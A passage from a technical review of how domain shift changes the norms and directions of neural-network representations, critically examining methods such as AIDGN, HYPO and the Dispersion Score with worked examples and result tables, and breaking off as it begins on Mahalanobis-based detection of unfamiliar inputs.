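When a layer has biases, a change of contrast changes the direction of its output as well as the norm. Suppose the weights turn an input into (4, 3) and the biases are (−2, 0). The output is then (2, 3), which lies 56° from the first axis. If the input is halved, the weights produce (2, 1.5) and the output is (0, 1.5), at 90°. If the input is doubled, the output is (6, 6), at 45°. The weaker the input, the more the biases determine the output's direction.

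Batch normalisation has the same effect in a trained network. It uses a stored mean m and standard deviation s for each entry h, along with a learned multiplier γ and a learned constant β:

γ(h − m)/s + β = (γ/s)h + (β − γm/s).

The second term doesn't depend on the input, so it is a bias. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) accordingly names additive biases and the additive shifts in normalisation layers as the main things to remove from a network that should be scale-equivariant. (Some systems compute m and s from the current batch even after training. If every activation in the batch is a times as large, so are m and s, and the factor a cancels.)

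Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over the entries of a single vector. Multiplying the vector by a positive factor multiplies both by the same factor, so the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Before the layer applies its learned multipliers and offsets, the output has mean 0 and variance 1 over its d entries, so its norm is √d for every input. Any differences in norm just after the layer come from those multipliers and offsets acting on different directions.

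The exact rule doesn't hold for ResNet-50, the image network used in many of the experiments on new domains, because its batch normalisation adds constants. A sketch of a dog also differs from a photograph of one by more than the scale of its pixel values, so the argument that this kind of shift shortens representations is looser.

### Weaker responses to unfamiliar inputs

Jin and colleagues expect weaker responses in new domains because training tunes the features to the source (training) domains. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism that would produce this effect. A trained weight matrix responds strongly to a small set of directions and hardly at all to the others. The representations of training inputs lie mostly within that set, but an unusual input has a larger component outside it. The weights shrink that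 component almost to zero, so the next layer receives a shorter vector, and the reduction accumulates from layer to layer.

To test this, they rotated handwritten digits from MNIST and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. They then compared the average squared norm of each layer's output, before adding the bias, with its value on ordinary images. The norm fell in the later layers as the rotation or noise increased. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trend on sketches and artistic renditions. Smaller networks also showed it, whether they used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

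These experiments also provide evidence that directions change. Kang, Setlur and colleagues measured the share of a representation's squared norm that lies along the directions the next weight matrix responds to most, and found that this share fell as the shift grew. Multiplying the representation by a constant doesn't affect the share, so it can fall only if the direction changes.

A layer can turn a rotation of its input into a loss of length in its output. Suppose a layer ignores everything outside a favoured subspace and scales everything inside it equally. If the share of the input's squared norm inside that subspace falls from 90% to 50% while the total norm stays the same, the angle between the input and the subspace grows from 18° to 45°, and the output becomes about 25% shorter. If the component inside the subspace still points the same way, the output keeps its direction, and the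 last layer would show only a change of norm even though the shift began as a change of direction. But that component may also have turned, so a fall in norm at the last layer is not evidence that the directions there are stable.

The theoretical support is conditional too. In deep, wide ReLU networks without biases, gradient descent with very small steps tends to produce weight matrices that pass on little more than one direction of their input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues prove that the final output is small if, in some layer, the representations of unfamiliar inputs have almost no component along that direction. They hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs meet this condition, and their measurements support this for the shifts they tested.

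They also found exceptions. Digits altered to fool the network had longer representations than ordinary digits at every layer. In a network that estimates age from face photographs, blur shortened the representations but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, lengthened them. The network also predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Whether a shift lengthens or shortens a representation depends on whether the new inputs contain more or less of what the features respond to.

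Shorter representations also move predictions towards the class frequencies of the training data. As the part of the score that depends on the input shrinks, the biases of the later layers account for a larger share of it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that these biases alone produce roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies of the training data. Across eight datasets, predictions moved towards this one as the inputs became less familiar. If the training set contained nine healthy eyes for every diseased one, a very unfamiliar photograph would tend to get a probability near 90% for "healthy", whatever it showed.

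### How a shorter representation changes the nearest prototype

The first section showed that length can determine which prototype is nearest by Euclidean distance. When a new domain shortens the representations, misclassified images go to classes with short prototypes. Suppose a network has learned the prototypes (4, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. An image from the training domain has a representation of length 4, 30° from A's prototype and 60° from B's. A similar image from a new domain has a representation with the same direction but length 1.

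| Representation | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Nearest by distance | Nearest by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.46, 2.00), length 4 | 4.3 | 13.0 | A | A |
| (0.87, 0.50), length 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | B | A |

The answer by Euclidean distance changes at a length of about 2.5.

If a classifier's last layer is linear and has no biases, a change in feature norm alone does not change the predicted class, because the norm multiplies all the class scores equally. When such a classifier fails in a new domain, the directions of the features must have changed.

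### Enlarging the norms instead of removing them

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Larger Norm More Transferable*, also blame poor accuracy in a new domain on short representations, but their remedy is to lengthen them. They work on unsupervised domain adaptation, where the network trains on images from the new (target) domain without their labels. They trained a network with a two-dimensional representation and plotted it directly, which preserves lengths and angles, unlike t-SNE. The target images clustered near the origin, where the classes overlapped.

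They considered two explanations. If the trouble is that source and target norms differ, pulling both averages towards any common value R should help equally. If the trouble is that the target norms are small, a larger R should help more. To test this, they added a penalty to the loss that pulls both average norms towards R. Even R = 1 helped, but larger values helped more, until the penalty made training unstable. They then dropped the common value and trained the network to increase the feature norm of every image slightly at each step. The table shows average accuracy on the target domain in per cent.

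| Dataset | Source training only | Average norms pushed to 25 | Norms enlarged step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 46.1 | 65.4 | 67.3 |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 80.7 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| Office-31 | 76.1 | 83.9 | 85.7 |

On VisDA2017, where the network is trained on computer-generated images and tested on real photographs, enlarging feature norms step by step raised accuracy from 52.4% to 76.1%. On Office-31, an earlier method, CDAN, scored higher than this one, at 86.6%, though it used ten crops of each test image.

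Gains this large are hard to explain by length alone, because length can change the predicted class only through the biases. But to produce longer representations for target images, the network has to learn features that respond to those images, which also changes the directions of the representations. The penalty may work mainly by training the network on unlabelled target images.

Xu and colleagues argue that short representations are vulnerable to slight angular changes in the decision boundary. But a boundary that rotates by 5° crosses short and long representations alike. Their argument holds better for disturbances that add a vector of fixed size to the representation. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 rotates a representation of norm 4 by 7° and one of norm 1 by 27°.

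The comparison between small and large R doesn't show that normalising is the worse remedy. Xu and colleagues describe R = 1 as feature normalisation, but their penalty acts on the average norm of a domain, so individual norms can still vary. Small values of R also make it harder for the softmax to reach high probabilities, so part of the benefit of a larger R may come from the scale it supplies. With the 65 classes of Office-Home and class weights of length 1, a probability of 0.9 requires a scale of about 6.3 by the formula of Ranjan and colleagues. A cosine classifier can reach this through its scale factor, but a network with an average feature norm of 1 needs longer class weights.

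### Angular invariance

Jin and colleagues tackle the harder problem of domain generalisation, in which no images from the target domain are available during training. Their method is called AIDGN. For a class y, let p_d(z | y) be the density of representations in source domain d and p_t(z | y) the density in the target domain. Their assumption from the first section, which they call angular invariance, is then

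p_t(u | y) = p_d(u | y).

Their first theorem states what follows for whole representations:

p_t(z | y) / p_d(z | y) = p_t(r | u, y) / p_d(r | u, y).

In the proof, rewriting z as a norm r and a direction multiplies both densities by the same geometric factor, which cancels in the ratio. Each density then splits into the density of the direction and the density of r given that direction. The directional densities are equal by assumption, so they also cancel. Comparing the two domains therefore requires comparing only the distributions of r given the direction, which is a single number rather than a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

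Since the target norms are unknown, Jin and colleagues have to assume a distribution for them. They take the target norms to be uniform over an interval of width δ and the source norms to be exponential with mean μ. The ratio is then

w = (μ/δ) exp(r/μ) ≈ (μ + r)/δ.

Both steps are rough. Under an exponential distribution, norms near zero are the most likely, which is odd for a network trained to respond strongly to its source images. The approximation is good only when r is much smaller than μ. At r = μ it gives 2μ/δ instead of 2.7μ/δ, and at r = 2μ it gives 3μ/δ instead of 7.4μ/δ.

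The loss is that of a cosine classifier with a margin, an angle M that training adds to the angle between a representation and its correct class:

L = −log( exp(κ cos(θ_y + M)) / (exp(κ cos(θ_y + M)) + Σ_(c≠y) exp(κ cos θ_c)) ).

The margin makes the correct class look further away than it is, so the representation has to move closer to it to achieve a low loss. In the experiments the scale κ is 110 and the margin is

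M = 0.001 (r + βμ_d) radians,

where μ_d is the average norm of domain d in the current batch and β lies between 0.05 and 0.5. In a domain with an average norm of 410, a representation of norm 410 gets a margin of 25° to 35°, depending on β, and one of norm 200 gets 13° to 23°. A second term in the loss keeps the average norm of each domain close to 410. The margin requires the correct label, so it exists only during training.

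The method therefore keeps the norm, even though it starts from the idea that the norm is what changes between domains. The margin also follows less strictly from the theorem than the derivation makes it seem. Jin and colleagues derive a formula for the class probabilities in the target domain, in which the ratio w multiplies the term of each class. In practice they estimate μ for each domain but not for each class, and use one δ throughout, so w is the same for all classes and cancels, leaving a plain cosine classifier. The margin appears because they reinterpret w as a disturbance of the angle and apply it only to the correct class. With a single source domain, their loss reduces to one already used for face recognition.

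### Testing the assumption

Jin and colleagues tested AIDGN on four collections, each with four domains. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four sets of photographs. OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. For each test, they trained a ResNet-50 on three domains and measured its accuracy on the fourth. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The CORAL method makes the means and covariances of the representations agree across the source domains.

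| Dataset | Standard training, reproduced | CORAL | AIDGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| VLCS | 77.7 | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| OfficeHome | 66.9 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 45.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| Average | 69.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |

AIDGN has the highest average of the methods compared, 1.8 points above standard training. Its lead over CORAL is only 0.6 points, and three quarters of that comes from TerraIncognita. On VLCS and OfficeHome the lead is 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs. For AIDGN, Jin and colleagues used a narrower search over settings, checked the network more often during training and, on two datasets, lowered the learning rate in stages. The CORAL figures come from an earlier benchmark without these changes.

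They also repeated the VLCS test with parts of the method removed. Accuracy was 78.4% without either the term that controls the average norm or the domain average μ_d in the margin, when each was removed separately. With both removed, it was 77.3%, slightly below the 77.7% of standard training. The gain over standard training on VLCS therefore depends on these two parts, which deal with average norms. Even the most reduced variant kept a margin that grows with r, so none of the versions is a plain cosine classifier, and the experiments cannot show whether normalising the representations alone would have helped.

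These results can also test angular invariance. If directions had the same distribution in every domain, a classifier that uses only angles would be equally accurate on a given class in all of them. AIDGN classified 97.6% of photographs correctly when photographs were held out of training, and 78.8% of sketches when sketches were held out. Under exact invariance, the network tested on sketches would also classify only about 79% of new images from its own training domains correctly, if the mix of classes were the same. That is hard to believe, because those domains include photographs. At one TerraIncognita location, accuracy was 38.5%. The strict assumption is almost certainly false for these datasets, although directions could still change less than norms do.

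### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

To compare the changes in norm and direction, one could take the average representation of a class in each of two domains and split the squared distance between them, as in the first section, into a length term, (r − s)², and an angle term, 2rs(1 − cos θ). If the norm falls from 20 to 14 and the direction turns by 7°, the length term is 36 and the angle term about 4, so most of the squared distance comes from the change in length. If the direction turns by 25° instead, the angle term is about 52, larger than the length term. Even a small angle can matter if the classes are close together.

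Recent measurements only partly separate changes in norm from changes in direction. *SphereVAD* reports angles of 5° to 8° between the average direction of its synthetic videos and those of three real collections, and calls the shift mainly directional, but these angles don't measure changes in norm. *E-BATS* (2025), a method for adapting speech-recognition models to new conditions, reports that the shift in the mean of the representations was 7.8 times as large as the shift in their covariance for artificial noise, and 2.0 times as large for differences in speaking style. A shift in the mean can change its length, its direction or both.

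In *RADAR*, Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) measure angles and distances inside several large pretrained models to try to predict which additional domains will improve a classifier for a target domain, without training it on every combination. For an input x and a companion x′, they form a triangle from the representations of x and x′ in one layer and the representation of x in the next. They record the angle between the step from x to x′ and the step from x′ to the next-layer point, and how much longer this two-step path is than the direct path from x to the next-layer point. They do this for 12 successive pairs of layers, then compare the results for companions from the same domain with those for companions from another.

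The angle in RADAR is an angle of a triangle, not the angle between two representations. If all representations from the second domain became shorter without changing direction, the triangle would change shape, and both the angle and the relative distance could change. For three of the four models compared, the angle alone predicted the benefit of an additional domain better than the distance alone, but this doesn't mean that domain shift is mainly a change of direction.

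Cadet and colleagues also built a version of RADAR from great-circle distances on the hypersphere, which depend only on the directions of the representations. The table shows how many percentage points each version's rank correlation with the actual gains in accuracy improved on that of a simple baseline, the distance between domain averages.

| Model and task | Ordinary distances | Directions only |
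|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| DINOv3, images | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, text | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma, text | 30.6 | 25.6 |

For three of the models, discarding the norms made the predictions worse, so the norms contained some information about how the domains were related. For DINOv3, the predictions improved without them. Each row comes from a single collection of domains, and most of the differences are small. On PACS, the dataset in Jin and colleagues' t-SNE plot, the standard version of RADAR with CLIP improved on the baseline by only 0.3 points.

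## Training on the unit hypersphere to generalise to new domains

AIDGN still uses the norm to set its margin. *HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) discards the norm in training as well as testing, and trains the directions of each class to agree across domains. Researchers had already used similar training to detect unfamiliar inputs, but *HYPO* adds a theoretical argument that it should improve accuracy on new domains.

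### How HYPO trains a network

HYPO passes each image through a standard network and then through a projection head, a small extra network with one hidden layer. The head outputs a representation with 128 entries for CIFAR-10 and 512 for collections with several domains. HYPO divides this representation by its norm to get u, and compares u with one prototype per class, also of length 1. The prototypes are moving averages. Whenever training processes an image of class c, HYPO replaces the prototype μ_c with the normalised version of

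0.95 μ_c + 0.05 u.

An image's influence on the prototype therefore halves after about 14 more images of its class.

The loss is a weighted sum of an alignment term and a separation term:

L_align = −(1/N) Σ_i log( exp(u_i·μ_y(i)/τ) / Σ_c exp(u_i·μ_c/τ) )

L_sep = (1/C) Σ_c log( (1/(C − 1)) Σ_(j≠c) exp(μ_c·μ_j/τ) ).

Here N is the number of images, C is the number of classes, y(i) is the class of image i, and τ = 0.1. The alignment term is the loss of a cosine classifier with a scale of 10 that uses prototypes instead of learned weights. Since all training domains share the prototypes, this term pulls photographs and sketches of dogs toward the same point.

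The separation term pushes the prototypes apart. Bai and colleagues prove that if the prototypes can move freely and C is at most d + 1, this term is smallest when the cosine between every pair is −1/(C − 1). The angle is then about 100° for the seven classes of PACS and 91° for the 65 classes of Office-Home. Ordinary training would also tend towards this arrangement if it ran long enough on balanced classes, because of neural collapse. HYPO's prototypes are averages of representations and can't move freely, so the separation term can change the network only through the newest images, each with a weight of 0.05.

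For training on several domains, Bai and colleagues add a term to the denominator of the alignment loss. It contains exp(u_i·u_j/τ) for every image j in the batch from the same domain as image i but from a different class. A painted dog and a painted elephant can have similar representations because they share a style, and this term pushes them apart. At test time, HYPO assigns an image to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity.

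Without the same-domain term, and with equally common classes, minimising L_align is maximum likelihood estimation under the von Mises-Fisher model of the first section, with κ = 1/τ = 10. This maximises the likelihood of the labels given the directions, so it does not force the directions to have the spread that κ = 10 implies. On PACS, the average cosine between a representation and its class prototype was 0.94, which in 512 dimensions would require a κ of roughly 4,000. The model motivates the form of the loss but describes the trained representations poorly.

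### Variation, separation and the error on new domains

The theoretical case for HYPO builds on Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They consider a single number φ computed from the input, such as one entry of a representation. Let P_e(φ | y) be its distribution for class y in domain e, and let ρ be a distance between distributions. The variation of φ is

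V(φ) = max over y, e, e′ of ρ( P_e(φ | y), P_e′(φ | y) ),

the largest difference between two domains within one class. What Ye and colleagues call informativeness, and Bai and colleagues call separation, is

I(φ) = average over y ≠ y′ of min over e of ρ( P_e(φ | y), P_e(φ | y′) ),

the difference between two classes in the domain where they are most alike, averaged over pairs of classes.

Suppose φ is 1 when a network detects pointed ears and 0 otherwise. In photographs, φ is 1 for 80% of cats and 20% of dogs. In sketches, it is 1 for 70% of cats and 30% of dogs. For a yes-or-no feature, the total variation distance is the difference between the two percentages. The variation is 0.1, because the percentage for each animal changes by 10 points between photographs and sketches. The separation is 0.4, the difference between cats and dogs in sketches, which is smaller than the difference in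 photographs.

Low variation on the training domains guarantees nothing about a new domain unless the domains are related. Ye and colleagues define this relation with an expansion function s, which is increasing, satisfies s(x) ≥ x, and tends to 0 as x tends to 0. A problem is learnable if, for every feature with enough separation, the variation over all domains is at most s applied to the variation over the training domains. This fails in their example, where the digit 0 has a red background and the digit 1 a blue one in every training domain, and the colours are swapped in the other domains. Background colour separates the training classes perfectly and has zero variation across the training domains, but it varies once the other domains are included. Since s(0) = 0, no expansion function can bound that variation.

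For a whole representation z, Ye and colleagues take the largest variation of any projection β·z, where β has length 1. Call this V_sup. Their main theorem uses total variation as the distance and states that, for a learnable problem,

err ≤ K · s(V_sup)^( α²/(α + d)² ).

Here err is the worst expected loss over all domains minus the worst over the training domains. The number α is part of a condition on how smooth the density of z is and how quickly its tails fall. It is unrelated to the scale of a cosine classifier. The constant K depends on d, α and the limits in that condition, among other things.

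### How much the bounds constrain

With d = 512 and α = 1, the exponent is 1/513², or about 0.0000038. Raising almost any number to such a small power gives a result very close to 1.

| s(V_sup) | Factor that multiplies K |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99998 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99995 |
| 10^(−12,042) | 0.9 |
| 10^(−79,222) | 0.5 |

A hundredfold reduction in variation lowers the bound by less than 0.002%, so for a network of this size the theorem gives no practical reason to reduce variation. In two dimensions the exponent would be 1/9, and the same reduction would lower the bound by 40%. A larger α also raises the exponent, which reaches 1/4 at α = d. But an α that large requires a very smooth density, and the constant K can then be enormous.

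The theorem also requires the representations of each class to have a density in d-dimensional space. Representations normalised to length 1 don't have one, because they lie on the surface of a sphere, which has zero volume. Bai and colleagues nevertheless quote the bound for a classifier based on normalised representations. Someone could perhaps prove a separate version of the theorem for densities on the hypersphere.

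Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound on error. For suitable expansion functions, they construct problems in which even the best classifier with variation ε has an error of at least a constant times s(ε). Variation therefore limits accuracy in some problems, though these needn't resemble photographs and sketches.

HYPO's own theorem concerns the step before this, from the training loss to the variation. If the average cosine between training representations and their prototypes is at least 1 − ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ

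V_sup ≤ O( ε^(1/3) + (log(2/δ)/N)^(1/6) + R^(1/3) ).

R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well this kind of network could fit random signs. The proof first shows that a high average cosine overall implies a high average cosine for every class in every training domain, if the classes and domains are equally common. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, so most representations must then lie near their prototype. If the representations of dog photographs and dog sketches both lie near the dog prototype, their distributions are close.

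The proof also gives the constant. With C classes and E training domains, V_sup is at most 10(CEγ)^(1/3), where γ is ε plus the two sampling terms. On PACS, with seven classes, three training domains and an ε of 0.06, the bound would be 10 × 1.26^(1/3), about 10.8, even if the sampling terms were zero. V_sup can't exceed 2, because projections of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, so the bound would be informative only if the average cosine were above 0.9996.

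A simpler calculation gives a tighter bound. If every class in every domain has an average cosine of 0.94, the average distance to the prototype is at most √(2 − 1.88), or 0.35. By the triangle inequality, the projections in two domains then differ by at most 0.69.

This difference is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move, on average, to turn it into the other. Ye and colleagues' theorem requires total variation distance, which can be large even when the Wasserstein distance is small. If every dog photograph had a projection of 0.500 and every dog sketch one of 0.501, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.001 but the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum. HYPO's theorem therefore can't guarantee the small variation that the error bound requires.

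It is still reasonable to expect a classifier to generalise across domains more easily if each class occupies the same place in all of them. This applies equally to unnormalised representations that lie close to shared prototypes. The hypersphere fixes the scale of distances, so the network can't bring points closer together merely by shrinking all the representations.

### Results on corrupted images and new domains

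For CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 500 passes through the data. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to the test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of these corruptions.

| Corruption | Cross-entropy | HYPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78.09 | 85.21 |
| Glass blur | 56.99 | 63.66 |
| Zoom blur | 88.47 | 93.28 |
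| Contrast | 94.11 | 94.53 |
| Brightness | 94.83 | 94.87 |
| Average of all 19 | 88.32 | 90.56 |

HYPO is ahead on every corruption, with the largest gains on noise and some kinds of blur. Contrast is the corruption closest to a pure change of scale, so one might expect a clear gain there if HYPO helped mainly by removing changes in norm. The gain on contrast is only 0.4 points, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because cross-entropy training already gets 94% on contrast, which leaves little room for improvement.

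To test on new domains, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and held out one domain at a time, as Jin and colleagues did. The table compares HYPO with ordinary training, CORAL and two other strong methods, GVRT and VNE. GVRT uses text descriptions to guide the representations, and VNE adjusts how evenly the representations spread over their dimensions.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS | TerraIncognita |
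|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 67.6 | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 68.7 | 78.8 | 47.7 |
| GVRT | 85.1 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| VNE | 86.9 | 65.9 | 78.1 | 50.6 |
| HYPO | 88.0 | 71.7 | 78.2 | 51.7 |

HYPO has the highest accuracy on three of the four collections. On VLCS, five of the methods in Bai and colleagues' comparison do better, as does AIDGN with 78.9%. Most of these differences are uncertain, because HYPO's standard error is 0.4 points. VLCS contains only photographs, so its domains differ less in style than those of PACS. On PACS, HYPO gains 5.2 points on sketches and between 0.8 and 2.5 points on the other three domains.

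The comparison between HYPO and CORAL is less controlled than it looks in the table. CORAL's figures for PACS, Office-Home and VLCS are identical to those Jin and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, so Bai and colleagues probably didn't retrain CORAL. They trained HYPO for 50 passes through the data, with its own search over learning rates, batch sizes and loss weights, and with two randomly altered copies of every image.

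### How much of the gain comes from normalising?

HYPO differs from ordinary training in many ways. Bai and colleagues removed or replaced several of its parts separately and got these accuracies on PACS, in per cent.

| Version | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 80.8 | 97.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| HYPO, prototypes learned by gradient descent | 88.0 | 80.7 | 97.5 | 80.7 | 86.7 |
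| HYPO without the separation term | 86.2 | 81.2 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| HYPO without same-domain comparisons | 87.8 | 82.9 | 98.2 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| Full HYPO | 87.2 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 84.5 | 88.0 |

Every version of HYPO in the table normalises its representations, so no row isolates the effect of normalising. The version with learned prototypes is the most useful for estimating that effect, because it is close to an ordinary cosine classifier. It beats ordinary training by 1.2 points on PACS, and replacing the learned prototypes with moving averages adds another 1.3. The projection head, separation term, same-domain comparisons and training schedule may also affect the 1.2-point gain. Unless some of these lower accuracy, normalising accounts for less than half of HYPO's total gain of 2.5 points, and possibly none of it.

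The alignment term contributes more than the separation term, whose removal lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points. That small drop may understate the importance of separation, because the denominator of the alignment term already pushes each image away from the other prototypes. The same-domain comparisons improve accuracy only on sketches and slightly lower it on the other three domains. Bai and colleagues found that a temperature as high as 0.9, which is a scale of only 1.1, reduced accuracy on PACS.

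Differences between methods also depend on how the networks are optimised. PCL, another contrastive method with one learned vector per class, got 86.3% on PACS with standard gradient descent, 1.7 points below HYPO. When Bai and colleagues combined both methods with SWAD, which averages the network's parameters over many training steps, PCL reached 88.7% and HYPO 89.0%. Adding HYPO to SWAD raised accuracy from 79.1% to 79.7% on VLCS and from 70.6% to 73.5% on Office-Home.

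They also checked whether training had reduced variation. For each class in PACS, they measured a smoothed Wasserstein distance between the representations of each pair of training domains, and found it much lower for HYPO than for ordinary training. But they don't state whether they normalised the ordinary network's representations first. If they didn't, longer representations alone would increase that network's distances. The measurement also covers only training domains, so it doesn't show how close the held-out domain came to them. Their only evidence of separation is a UMAP plot, a two-dimensional rendering with much the same weaknesses as t-SNE.

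A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, once with z and once with z/r, keeping the projection head, image alterations and schedule the same and choosing the best scale for each. *HYPO* doesn't include this comparison.

### Other tests of normalising

*Domain-aware Triplet loss in Domain Generalization* (2023) compares versions of one method with and without a normalised representation space. A triplet loss trains a model to represent each image closer to another image of the same class than to one of a different class, by at least a fixed margin. On PACS, normalisation helped the representations to cluster but lowered accuracy when the held-out domain was photographs. On VLCS, training didn't converge without normalisation.

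The failure on VLCS shows that normalising can be essential for training, but it doesn't show that directions are more stable between domains. How hard a fixed margin is to satisfy depends on the length of the representations, so the objective is less stable when the network can change that length. Constraining the representations to the unit hypersphere removes that problem even if all the data come from one domain.

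An ordinary convolution takes inner products between a filter and small patches of its input. *Single Domain Generalization via Normalised Cross-correlation Based Convolutions* (2023) replaces these with normalised cross-correlations, which compare the pattern in a patch with the filter regardless of the patch's overall strength. On Digits-DG, a collection of digit images in several styles, this change alone improved performance by 19.7% over ordinary training. Relaxing the normalisation in unimportant regions improved it further, because full normalisation can give nearly blank patches the same importance as patches that contain part of a digit. The large gain suggests that local contrast matters a lot for this kind of shift. However, normalising patches throughout a network can change the direction of the final representation, which dividing that representation by its norm can't do.

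A more recent paper, *SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues, 2026), studies self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels. It builds on LeJEPA, which trains different crops of an image to have similar representations while pushing the representations as a whole towards a Gaussian distribution. SPHERE-JEPA replaces the Gaussian with a uniform distribution over the unit hypersphere. Nicollier and colleagues prove that this distribution minimises the worst-case bias of three simple predictors, including nearest-neighbour regression, within the classes of targets they consider.

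They trained a linear classifier on each frozen network to test the learned representations. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent, from one run for ImageNet-1K and averaged over four runs for the rest.

| Pretraining data and network | Gaussian | Hypersphere |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, large transformer (ViT-B/14) | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet-100, small transformer (ViT-Tiny) | 70.7 | 71.9 |
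| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 72.5 | 71.2 |
| Galaxy10, ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 72.1 |

The hypersphere does better with both transformers and worse with both ResNets, so it has no general advantage here. Nicollier and colleagues also trained linear classifiers for seven other image datasets on the ImageNet-1K networks. Average accuracy was 54.1% for the hypersphere and 52.4% for the Gaussian. When a slowly updated copy of the network supplied the training targets, the difference shrank to 0.2 points. These classifiers learned from labelled images of each new dataset, which makes the task easier than generalising to an unseen domain.

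The experiment also compares two similar targets, a nearly constant norm and an exactly constant one. In the 256 dimensions of the projection head, a standard Gaussian vector has a norm of about 16, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Both constraints act on the projection head's output, while the linear classifiers use the representation before it.

### Predicting accuracy from class separation

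If separation between classes matters for generalisation, it should help to predict how accurate a network will be on shifted data. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, test this without using labels from the shifted data. They sort the test images by the class that the network predicts, compute the centroid μ_j of each group and the overall mean μ, and define the Dispersion Score as

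S = log( Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) ),

where m_j is the number of images in group j and k is the number of classes. A regression line fitted to datasets with known error then turns the score into an estimate for a new dataset.

Xie and colleagues motivate the score by showing that the distance between training and test data can be a misleading guide to accuracy. The Fréchet distance to the training data, which compares means and covariances, was almost the same for two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 (223.36 and 224.04), but accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second.

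They also tested the score on imbalanced data, with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, while still predicting accuracy on balanced classes. The table gives R² averaged over three networks, where R² is the share of the variation in error between test sets that a straight line explains. ProjNorm fine-tunes the network on the test images and measures how far its parameters end up from those of a network fine-tuned on the training images.

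| Test data | Dispersion Score | ProjNorm | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, balanced | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10-C, imbalanced | 0.953 | 0.873 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100-C, balanced | 0.962 | 0.985 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100-C, imbalanced | 0.961 | 0.948 | 0.883 |

The Dispersion Score loses little accuracy under imbalance, mainly because of the weights m_j. Without them, R² on imbalanced CIFAR-10-C fell from 0.959 to 0.675 for a ResNet-18, probably because the centroid of a small group is unreliable. Only the test data were imbalanced, so these experiments don't show how well the score works for a network trained on imbalanced classes.

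The main experiments use raw representations and squared Euclidean distance, so these results aren't evidence for angular distance. Halving the length of every representation without changing its direction would cut every squared distance to a quarter and lower S by log 4, or 1.39, but it wouldn't change a cosine classifier's accuracy. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that noise shortens the representations of CIFAR-10 images, so part of the score's success may come from the norm.

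Xie and colleagues normalised on PACS, Office-31 and Office-Home, where R² averaged 0.855, 0.836 and 0.853. These results suggest that separation remains informative on more natural shifts, but they don't say how they normalised or report the raw score on the same data. A method that predicts accuracy from how well the network recognises rotated images did almost as well on PACS (0.850) and Office-Home (0.832).

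Xie and colleagues found that compactness, measured as the average squared distance of representations from their group's centroid, was largely unrelated to error on CIFAR-10-C. This seems to conflict with *HYPO*, which trains each class to be compact, but Xie and colleagues compared test sets on one network, whereas HYPO changes how the network is trained. The distance measure also uses raw distances, so a corruption that shortens all representations makes the groups look more compact even as accuracy falls. Repeating the measurement on normalised representations would show whether compactness is uninformative or whether changes in norm obscure its relation to error.

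## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with normalised features

An OOD detector has to flag objects that belong to none of the training classes, whereas the methods of the previous section are meant to classify familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they score the representations of a trained network without retraining it. This makes the effect of normalising much easier to isolate than in *HYPO*, because one can score the same representations with and without their norms. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* made this comparison for 44 ImageNet classifiers, and normalising improved detection for 41.

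### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis score for this task in 2018. The detector first computes the mean μ_c of the training representations in each class. It then pools the deviations from these means over all N training images into one covariance matrix,

Q = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − μ_y(i))(z_i − μ_y(i))ᵀ,

where y(i) is the class of image i. A new representation z gets the distance

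D(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the detector flags the input if D(z) is above a threshold.

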